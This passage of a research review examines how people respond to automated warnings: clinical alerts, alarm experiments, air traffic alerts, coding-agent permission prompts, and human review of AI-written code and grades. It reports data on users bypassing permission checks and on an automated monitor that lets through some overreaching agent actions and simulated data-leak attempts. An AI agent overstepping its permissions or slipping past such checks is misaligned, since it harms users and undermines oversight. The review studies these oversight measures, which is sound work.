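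Many of these overrides were justified, for example because the patient had already tolerated the combination. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected studies in which pharmacists or doctors had judged overrides against published guidelines. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77 percent of drug-allergy alerts, and 92 percent of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 60 percent of drug-interaction alerts, but only 12 percent of those overrides were appropriate. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have tried to fix the allergy alerts first, even though doctors were more often wrong to override the interaction alerts.

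Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that a pattern like this may not be fatigue. Tired doctors would probably dismiss all kinds of alerts at similar rates. Doctors who dismiss the wrong ones may instead be underestimating how dangerous interactions are, in which case clearer alerts would help more than fewer alerts. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one stated how to measure alert fatigue, and its method was to count alerts. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes, but no one has yet validated this measure.

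*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that warn doctors when a patient's genes make them process common painkillers slowly. The number of alerts rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, but doctors accepted between 60 and 66 percent of them every year. They accepted 40 percent of alerts for patients with a previous prescription for such a painkiller and 96 percent for patients without one. Doctors who dismissed alerts without thinking would not have treated the two groups so differently, although the figures don't show whether it was safe to override the alerts.

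### Matching the alarm's record

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the share of alarms that are true and measure how people respond. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to all of them or none.

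Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, responding to a random 75 percent of them makes 62.5 percent of decisions right, while responding to all of them makes 75 percent right. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, a person should respond to every alarm that has more than a 3.2 percent chance of being true. The flags from the detector described above exceed that threshold at 1 percent prevalence, when 15 percent of them are right, but not at 0.1 percent. At that lower prevalence, ignoring the flags is sensible unless checking them takes little effort.

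In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested how people respond to alarms when they can check them. Students in a simulated chemical plant did arithmetic while an alarm system monitored containers for quality. In every condition, the system caught 80 percent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were bad so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true.

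In the first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was true. After some practice, they responded to about 16 percent of alarms when 10 percent were true and to nearly all when 70 percent or more were true. Of the 35 students who received alarms that were true at most half the time, 16 ignored over 90 percent of the alarms. This is the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore true ones.

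In the second experiment, students could check a container's true state in about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90 percent of alarms were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision on 98 percent. But checking took time from their other work. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 arithmetic problems per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Making each check take 14 seconds changed little. Adding a third task brought the effect back, and students whose alarms were 90 percent false ignored most of them.

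A reviewer of AI output can usually check a flag, so the second experiment is the more encouraging comparison. But a reviewer with a long queue and other work is more like the students with three tasks.

### When is an aid worse than none?

According to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an automated aid has to be before it helps. They put the threshold at about 70 percent. Below that, people made less accurate diagnoses with the aid than without it. Reliability explained 41 percent of the variation in the results, so other conditions mattered too.

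The 70 percent figure measures how often the aid is right overall, which is misleading when faults are rare. If 1 percent of items have faults, the detector that catches 90 percent of them is right about 95 percent of the time, even though 85 percent of its flags are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99 percent of the time but catch no faults. For rare faults, an organization has to look separately at how often the flags are right and how many faults get no flag.

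### Warnings and silence

People learn from false alarms that a detector's warnings are unreliable, and from missed faults that the absence of a warning doesn't reliably mean that nothing is wrong. Meyer therefore distinguished compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which in this narrower sense means doing nothing when there is no warning.

Schuler pooled results from many experiments and found that people complied with warnings more when a larger share of the warnings were right, and relied more on the absence of a warning when it was more often right. Small changes in how often the absence of a warning is right can have large effects. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students checked almost no unflagged containers when 98 percent of them were good, but about 40 percent when 93 percent were good. When students also had a third task, they checked only about 9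 percent at the 93 percent level.

The two effects partly overlap. Schuler describes a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues with aids that were right 60 percent of the time. An aid that missed faults weakened only reliance, but an aid that gave false alarms weakened both reliance and compliance, and its users did worse on their other task than people with no aid. However, student pilots in a study by Wickens and Colcombe did better when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equally common. It can therefore be worth accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses.

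### Air traffic controllers who did not stop listening

The best-known evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work, who receive an alert when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data around 495 of these alerts. Overall, 45 percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent.

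Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that any of the unanswered alerts were true. Controllers at those centers did not respond more slowly either, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. A companion conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and reports that those with a higher rate of false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close.

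Controllers watch the same aircraft that the system does, so they can judge an alert from what they already know. They are like the students who could check, except that checking is part of their main task. More than half of the alerts were also true, so controllers had good reason to keep taking them seriously. The study compares only a few facilities, and it doesn't show what would happen if nearly every alert were false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from one West African system to be false. Controllers there may have much less reason to take an alert seriously.

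Even the share of unnecessary alerts is hard to establish. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that in centers that handle aircraft between airports, 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based this partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the estimate can't be used to judge whether controllers were right to ignore an alert.

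### Approving what a coding agent wants to do

A coding agent's requests for permission to run commands are much like frequent false alarms, because each suggests that a command might be dangerous and nearly all the commands are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97 percent. Many users avoid the requests. According to the later article, 62 percent had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

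Users who approve 97 percent of an agent's requests may have stopped reading them, or the requests may be sensible. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could come from growing fatigue, better agents, or a change in which users still see requests. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back. But a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

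Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid professional testers would notice danger in a coding environment. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent among testers who saw the command early in the session and about 5 percent among those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

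So the high approval rate in this test did not just reflect good requests, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even early in the session, 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command. The share who refused it was 12 percentage points lower later in the session, which is consistent with fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. The testers also knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

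The published results don't include how often testers rejected harmless commands, which is needed to calculate sensitivity. If they rejected 3 percent, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, compared with 2.85 for Ana. To catch 80 percent of dangerous commands just by being more suspicious, they would have to reject about half of the harmless ones. Telling such users to be more careful would make the agent almost unusable unless they also learned to recognize dangerous commands.

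A better test would follow the same people over several weeks and show them dangerous commands at random points. If they caught most of the commands at first, fewer later, and more again after a break, that would be strong evidence of fatigue. A low catch rate from the first day would point to poor knowledge, low stakes or requests that are hard to read. Recording whether people expanded the full command before approving it would help show whether they hadn't looked at it or hadn't understood it.

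The share of an AI code reviewer's comments or a code-analysis tool's warnings that developers act on is hard to interpret for the same reason. A developer may skip a comment because it is wrong, because it is trivial, or because the last ten were wrong. To separate these reasons, someone would have to judge a sample of the skipped comments, as pharmacists did with overridden drug alerts, and see whether developers skip more of the good ones over time.

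Forecasts of how much work AI flags will save can leave out how reviewers react to false alarms. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checks on applications for US food assistance. Choosing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. The simulation assumes that 80 percent of flags are right and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they are shown, no matter how many false flags they have seen. People in the alarm experiments kept responding when 70 percent or more of the alarms were true, so the assumption about reviewers is plausible if 80 percent of flags are right. But Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that AI's ability to find these payment errors is largely unproven.

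### Fewer warnings and more misses

The simplest remedy is to raise the detector's threshold so that it flags only the more suspicious outputs, though this always risks more misses. Suppose the detector that flags 90 percent of faults and 5 percent of sound outputs is adjusted to flag only 1 percent of sound outputs. If the suspicion scores of faulty and sound outputs follow normal curves of equal width, it then flags 73 percent of faults. The table compares the two settings for 10,000 outputs at 1 percent prevalence.

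| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 495 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 42% |
| Faults with no flag | 10 | 27 |
| Faults caught if the reviewer checks every flag | 90 | 73 |
| Faults caught if the reviewer checks only the share that are usually right | 14 | 31 |

A reviewer who checks every flag misses 17 more faults at the higher threshold, but one who matches their response to the detector's record, as most of Bliss's students did, catches more than twice as many faults there as at the lower one. The best threshold therefore depends on how reviewers respond, so an organization that tests only the detector will not know which setting is safer.

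Hospitals have tried reducing the number of alarms from patient monitors. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a study in which staff adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15 percent. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43 percent, reportedly without harm to patient safety. But serious events are rare, so a study can easily miss a small increase in harm unless it counts the true alarms that the new limits suppress. Cutting the number of warnings also doesn't guarantee that people will heed the rest. According to the 2024 analysis that found a 90 percent override rate for drug interaction alerts, override rates stayed high even after hospitals significantly reduced the number of alerts.

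Graded warnings keep the weaker flags but mark them as less likely to be right. In the example, the 172 strong flags would be right 42 percent of the time and the 413 weak ones about 4 percent. A reviewer who ignored every weak flag would miss the same 17 faults that the higher threshold misses. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, even the weak flags are only just worth acting on. Manzey and colleagues report that in earlier work, graded alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other way to check.

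Grouping flags reduces interruptions without removing any warning. If each flag has a 15 percent chance of being right and the flags are independent, a group of ten has about an 80 percent chance of containing at least one real fault. But a reviewer who dismisses the whole group after checking one or two flags misses more than one real fault on average. Grouping is safer when the flags share a cause, because one check may then resolve them all.

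Anthropic measured how often the automated check that replaces approval requests blocks harmless actions and how often it misses harmful ones. A fast first stage, which errs toward blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Adding a slower second stage that rechecked every action the first had blocked cut that rate to 0.4 percent. But the share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent for real overreaching actions and from 1.8 to 5.7 percent for simulated attempts to leak data. The test included only 52 real overreaching actions, so the 17 percent is a rough estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

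In Anthropic's later test with the paid testers, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers' own rejections would have raised this only to 89.6 percent, because they caught just six commands that the check had allowed. A wrong block also tires people less than an unnecessary request, because the agent usually finds another way without asking. It turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For routine work, people review the result at the end of the task. One team at Adobe runs its agents with the automated check, and its engineers review the finished pull requests.

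## How do developers review AI-written code?

Many coding agents now work for long stretches without asking for permission, so people often check their work mainly by reviewing the finished pull request, a proposed change to a software project, before merging it into the shared code. Reviewers look for defects, judge whether the change fits the project's design, and learn enough about it to maintain it later. When a colleague wrote the change, reviewers know that person's record and can ask about their choices. They have little of this information for an AI-written pull request, and the person who submitted it may not understand it. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) also note in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* that a language model's strengths are uneven and that it presents risky and routine code with the same confidence.

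### What reviewers say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Their answers showed that 64.9 percent initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, while 10.9 percent trusted them more. When asked directly, 61.1 percent said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change.

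| Share of respondents | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve despite a remaining doubt and write it down | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the change until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
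| Stop and ask for more information if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The question about doubt described part of a code change that was probably correct but that the reviewer had no time to verify. These answers describe a lower threshold for rejecting AI-written code, because someone who blocks such a change needs less evidence of a fault.

Respondents reported using different methods to check AI-written code, but not more of them. For complicated logic, the share who run or inspect tests rose from 52.1 to 65.0 percent, and the share who rewrite part of the code themselves rose from 11.1 to 20.5 percent, while fewer ask for clarification. Reviewers use tests more but accept them less often as a reason to approve. This is possibly because an agent could have written the tests too, and a test that repeats the code's mistaken assumption will pass.

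Of the 158 respondents who said AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5 percent mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1 percent mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports that respondents did not reject changes just because an AI had written them. Before reviewing a change, respondents wanted more than a pass on the project's automated tests. They also wanted a limited scope, reasons specific to the project, further validation, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge.

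The survey may exaggerate how differently developers treat human-written and AI-written code. The human-written version of each paired question always came first, with the AI-written version on the same page, so respondents could easily infer that the researchers expected different answers. They may also have pictured a small fix by a trusted colleague for the human-written version and a sprawling change by a stranger's agent for the AI-written one. Also, people who say they would block a doubtful change may approve it in practice when ten more are waiting for review.

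### What projects record

Public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code, keep a record of who reviewed each pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in projects that at least 100 users had bookmarked. It also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within projects that had both.

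| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Across all projects, people visibly reviewed fewer than one in six AI-written pull requests. But in projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of each. Much of the apparent neglect of AI-written code therefore comes from projects that record few reviews of it, and some of those may be one-person projects with no second reviewer.

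People left an average of 2.2 comments on AI-written pull requests and 2.6 on human-written ones, counting only those where a person took part. About a quarter of the comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check. Without these and other automated commands, the averages are 1.4 and 2.4. That larger gap overstates the difference in scrutiny, because a reviewer who tells an agent to fix something has usually found a problem. The remaining comments also include remarks like "thanks", which involve no scrutiny.

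In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that those in which people reviewed AI-written code had 11.8 percent more rounds than those about human-written code. Two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued past the first round of human review, with an agent replying. More rounds could mean more careful review, but they could also mean that the agent needed several attempts to do what the reviewer asked.

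A merged change may also show no sign that a person corrected it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from coding agents and found that 79.1 percent showed neither a round of feedback and revision nor a correction by the reviewer. The share with visible human involvement was 59 percent for GitHub's Copilot but under 1 percent for OpenAI's Codex, which made up almost half the sample, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of agents. Developers may also use the agents differently, for example by correcting one agent's work before opening a pull request and another's afterward.

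None of these studies can detect when a developer reads a change without commenting on it. A developer who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong may leave the same record as one who approves it unread.

### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28 percent.

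Reviewers became more lenient toward AI-written pull requests but not toward human-written ones. In January, they approved 31 percent of AI-written and 38 percent of human-written pull requests in the same projects. By June, they approved AI-written ones about ten percentage points more often than human-written ones. AI-written changes had not become smaller, so size does not explain the shift. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits the pattern best, meaning that reviewers approve more out of routine. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality and that the agents received updates during the period.

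The study's main argument is that reviewers who had simply learned that the agents were good would approve more often but inspect just as closely. Lijo's search model contradicts this, because the best checking time in Lijo's example falls by 28 percent when the error rate halves from 10 to 5 percent. Comments are also an imperfect measure of inspection, because reviewers mostly write them when they find something to change. If the code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more and comment less. The study found this correlation, but habituation would produce it too.

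The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This suggests that queues grew, which could make reviewers hurry even if they trusted the code no more than before. It doesn't show that people read for longer, because the time includes waiting. The fall in approvals of human-written changes also has several possible explanations, such as developers handing routine work to agents and keeping the harder changes for themselves.

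*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests over a longer period and found that oversight had increased. In mid-2025, more than half of the pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written ones. This may not conflict with the findings on experienced reviewers, because people can review more pull requests while spending less effort on each. The two studies also cover different projects and only partly overlapping periods.

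For 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had told the agent to write the code. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. This developer knows what the change should do, but may miss errors caused by their own mistaken instructions. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that independent review was more common for agent-written code if they counted this developer as an independent reviewer, and more common for human-written code if they did not. Whether people review AI-written code less therefore depends on what counts as a review.

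### Experiments on labels and complexity

In an experiment, researchers know which code is wrong and can change one condition at a time. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues had 385 developers review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. The code was simple or complex, and the revision was correct or incorrect and labeled as written by a human or an AI.

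Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions or on how much complexity affected them. This contrasts with the survey, in which most practitioners said they treated AI-written changes more strictly, but it doesn't prove that labels never matter. Survey respondents could consider everything that usually comes with an AI-written change, such as its size or a submitter who can't explain it, while in the experiment only the label differed.

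Complexity could lead reviewers to accept faulty revisions in two ways. It may lower their sensitivity by making faults harder to see, or it may raise their criterion for rejecting, because a complicated revision looks competent and rejecting it takes effort to justify. Reviewers would reject fewer correct revisions if only the criterion rose, but more if only sensitivity fell. Reviewers who miss faults because they can't follow the code need a simpler change or better evidence more than a reminder to be strict.

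Labeling code as AI-written affected how students reviewed it in a small laboratory study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024). The researchers had 28 students check and repair short pieces of code written by a language model, and recorded their eye movements and their actions in the code editor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that students who knew the code's source searched and verified more, and that their mental workload rose. According to Rahman and colleagues, these students also performed better in some respects.

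The results may differ because the tasks were different. Tang's students had to find and repair faults, so a warning could prompt them to gather more evidence. Singh's participants had to accept or reject a suggestion, which they could do without investigating further.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese et al., 2026) tested prejudice more directly. The researchers gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, each with two possible fixes that compiled and passed the relevant tests. Participants chose the better fix for each flaw and explained why. The researchers then told them that a human had written one fix and an AI the other, and let them choose again. In fact, GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other.

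Some participants switched to the fix they believed a human had written, and some admitted to this preference. No human had written any of the fixes, so the switches could not reflect a real difference between human and AI work. But most participants ignored the information about who had written the code; they favored fixes that kept the program's existing functions working and came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw.

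The experiment showed a bias, but not necessarily a harmful one. Participants had to pick one of two fixes, so preferring the supposedly human one did not mean rejecting sound work altogether. If two fixes look equally good, a reviewer can reasonably choose the one whose author they expect to be more reliable. The preference is harmful when reviewers choose the human fix despite better evidence for the AI-written one, or when they reject the only fix available because AI wrote it and leave the flaw in place.

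### More code and the same number of reviewers

Agents can write code faster than people can read it, and practitioners often complain that review has become the bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67 percent said pull requests had become larger. Forty-five percent said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review had become slower according to 38 percent and faster according to 25 percent.

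The survey also suggests that developers can keep reviewing AI-written code but do so less thoroughly. Eighty-two percent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all of it before merging. But 58 percent said they understand what the code is meant to do without understanding every detail, and another 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

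CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe they have too few human reviewers. Respondents reported their impressions, not measured times. But other evidence is consistent with the survey's findings. In a survey by BairesDev, a software services company, 67 percent of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-written code than a year earlier. The longer waits that Yu and colleagues measured on GitHub are also consistent with a growing backlog.

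The search model gives a rough idea of how this could affect quality. Suppose a reviewer has been spending the best length of time, 12.3 minutes, on each pull request, then gets 25 percent more of them but no more time, which leaves 9.9 minutes for each. If 10 percent have a fault, the share still faulty after review rises from 0.85 to 1.4 percent. If each change also takes 25 percent longer to search, the share rises to 2.1 percent, more than double the original, even though the reviewer works just as hard and trusts the code no more than before. Larger changes are also likely to be more complex, and in the experiment, complexity led to more wrong acceptances.

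Volunteer projects face the same pressure from strangers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one-time contributors to 294 open-source projects had about 18 percent fewer of their changes merged than they otherwise would have. Some of this drop may be the right response to a flood of poor submissions, but projects may also be turning away newcomers with good ones. Hora and Robbes (2026) found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

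Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to understand why accounts of review conflict. They used language models to label the themes in a sample of 3,100, then mapped 67 relationships between factors such as workload, thoroughness and reviewers' skill. They conclude that whether software gets better or worse depends on the expertise of a team's reviewers and how the team organizes review, rather than on AI itself. The map records what practitioners believe, and the researchers offer it as a set of hypotheses to test. People who write about AI online tend to be enthusiasts, vendors or people with a recent bad experience.

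### Directing attention to the risky parts

Reviewers who can't read everything closely need to decide which changes to focus on. In the LeadDev survey, 68 percent of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Heander and colleagues worked with JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, to design a way of reviewing AI-written changes that affect several files. Seventeen practitioners listed the problems they had with such changes, and seven of them returned to sketch solutions. The problems they most often marked as dangerous were about trust.

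The resulting design has three levels, taking reviewers from an overview of the whole change to an analysis of individual files and then to short pieces of code. The tool rates the risk of each file and each line so reviewers can spend their time where a fault is more likely or would do more harm. Other features include a guided walk-through of the change and a "security cage".

The researchers built a partly interactive prototype and showed an animation of it to 43 practitioners. Average ratings for the three levels ranged from 3.50 to 3.91 out of 5. Of the respondents, 63 percent expected the design to reduce their overall effort, and 52 percent expected it to reduce the effort of deciding what to trust. But a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, and the evaluation measured opinions of an animation, not whether anyone would find more faults or work faster with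 the tool.

How much a tool that marks risky code would help depends on the accuracy of its ratings. Suppose a reviewer has five minutes for a change with one fault, and finding it takes five minutes on average. Searching evenly finds the fault 63 percent of the time. If the tool marks a fifth of the code as risky and that part contains the fault 80 percent of the time, the best plan is to spend about 3.2 minutes on the marked part and 1.8 on the rest, which finds the fault 84 percent of the time. But if the ratings are no better than chance, the marked part contains the fault only 20 percent of the time, and the same plan finds it 48 percent of the time. Reviewers would then find more faults without the tool, though they may feel that it makes them more efficient.

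Teams can also sort changes by their possible consequences, which are often easier to judge than the chance of a fault. In Kerner's article, CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, recommends sending changes to payments, access rights, database structure or shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. Most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and if an engineer releases risky changes without asking for human review, it goes back to requiring review for that engineer's changes. This is one vendor's account of its own practice, with no defect rates for the changes that people did not review.

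### Too trusting or too wary?

In a controlled experiment, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the changes were complex, which is the strongest evidence of excessive trust. Developers probably also trust large changes too much when they arrive in a long queue, although the evidence is indirect. Much of the problem may be that reviewers can't spot the faults, in which case being more skeptical would help them little.

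The evidence that reviewers are too wary is weaker, and comes mainly from what they say and from the participants who switched away from a fix when they learned that an AI had written it. If reviewers did apply their stated rules to every AI-written change, they would probably be too strict with small, well-tested ones. Suppose a reviewer thinks a change has a 10 percent chance of being faulty, and blocking a sound change wastes 20 minutes. If a missed fault would waste 60 minutes, as it might in an internal report's layout, the reviewer should approve the change, because blocking is worthwhile only above a 25 percent chance of a fault. If a missed fault would waste 600 minutes, as it might in payment code, the threshold drops to 3.2 percent and the reviewer should block the change.

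Who wrote the code matters in this calculation only because it affects how likely a fault is. A team that is strict with all AI-written code and lenient with all human-written code will waste time on harmless changes and miss serious faults in its colleagues' work. Rahman and colleagues warn that requiring extra checks for every AI-written change, regardless of the evidence provided with it, could waste effort and hold back sound work.

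To find out whether its reviewers more often approve faulty code or reject sound code, a team would have to record the faults that surface after approval and have someone recheck a sample of rejected changes. It would have to do this separately for simple and complex changes. In the LeadDev survey, only 22 percent of respondents said their organizations track even the defects that reach users.

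## How do people review AI-written text and AI judgments?

A programmer can test a doubtful function by running it. Someone reviewing a text or a judgment, such as a letter to a patient or a grade, has to compare it with a source, make the judgment again, or notice that something is missing. Some of these checks are much harder than others, but an experiment on teachers shows that reviewers leave errors in place even when finding them takes almost no effort.

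### Grades that were wrong on purpose

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise each, with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. Each exercise had five answers, and the teachers had a list of which were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

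The researchers measured how far this grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22 percent larger if teachers thought an AI had assigned the grade. That estimate adjusts for the teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than the 22 percent suggests.

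Neither simple overtrust nor simple distrust of AI explains these results. If teachers trusted AI too much, they would have left more of the error in place in both scenarios, but with lenient grades the label had no measurable effect, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Teachers also rated the AI less favorably than the colleague. If they distrusted AI, they should have corrected its harsh grades more than a colleague's, but they didn't.

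Megalokonomou offers another explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," but they don't give a lenient AI the same credit. In Goulas and colleagues' statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh grades. Their interpretation requires teachers to have thought a harsh AI was more able than an equally harsh colleague, but they report that teachers rated the colleague as more able in both scenarios. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their grades.

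The result for lenient grades is also imprecise, because its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two scenarios, but we would need a larger experiment to tell whether the label makes no difference to lenient grades.

The label's effect on harsh grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, but close to zero among older teachers and those less confident with technology. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that people who know technology well will be better at overruling it.

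These teachers only had to count the correct answers and give two points for each, so the experiment measures their willingness to overrule a grade rather than their ability to see that it is wrong. Even with a colleague's grade, the average gap was 46 percent of the original error when the grade was too harsh and 64 percent when it was too lenient. Some of that gap may have been deliberate, since teachers said in their comments that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade. But teachers should be about equally generous whichever label they saw, so generosity can't easily explain the difference between the labels.

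Every proposed grade was wrong, so a teacher who distrusted them all would have done well. The experiment therefore can't show how often teachers would have changed a fair grade, or whether the label affected how well they told wrong grades from fair ones or how readily they changed grades in general. It does show that an AI label can affect professionals' judgments, while the experiment with developers did not find that labels affected their decisions about code.

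Some faulty judgments are harder to recognize than a wrong grade because each one looks reasonable by itself. In a 2025 University of Washington experiment, people chose among job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. Their choices showed little bias without recommendations, but when the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks about 90 percent of the time. A person comparing two qualified candidates may have no reason to object to either, so detecting the bias requires checking which groups the AI favors across many recommendations.

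### Checking figures against a table

Many organizations have an AI extract facts from documents and then ask people to confirm them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted for a particular year and category of emissions. The worker had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors modeled on those of real language models.

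They varied three conditions at random:

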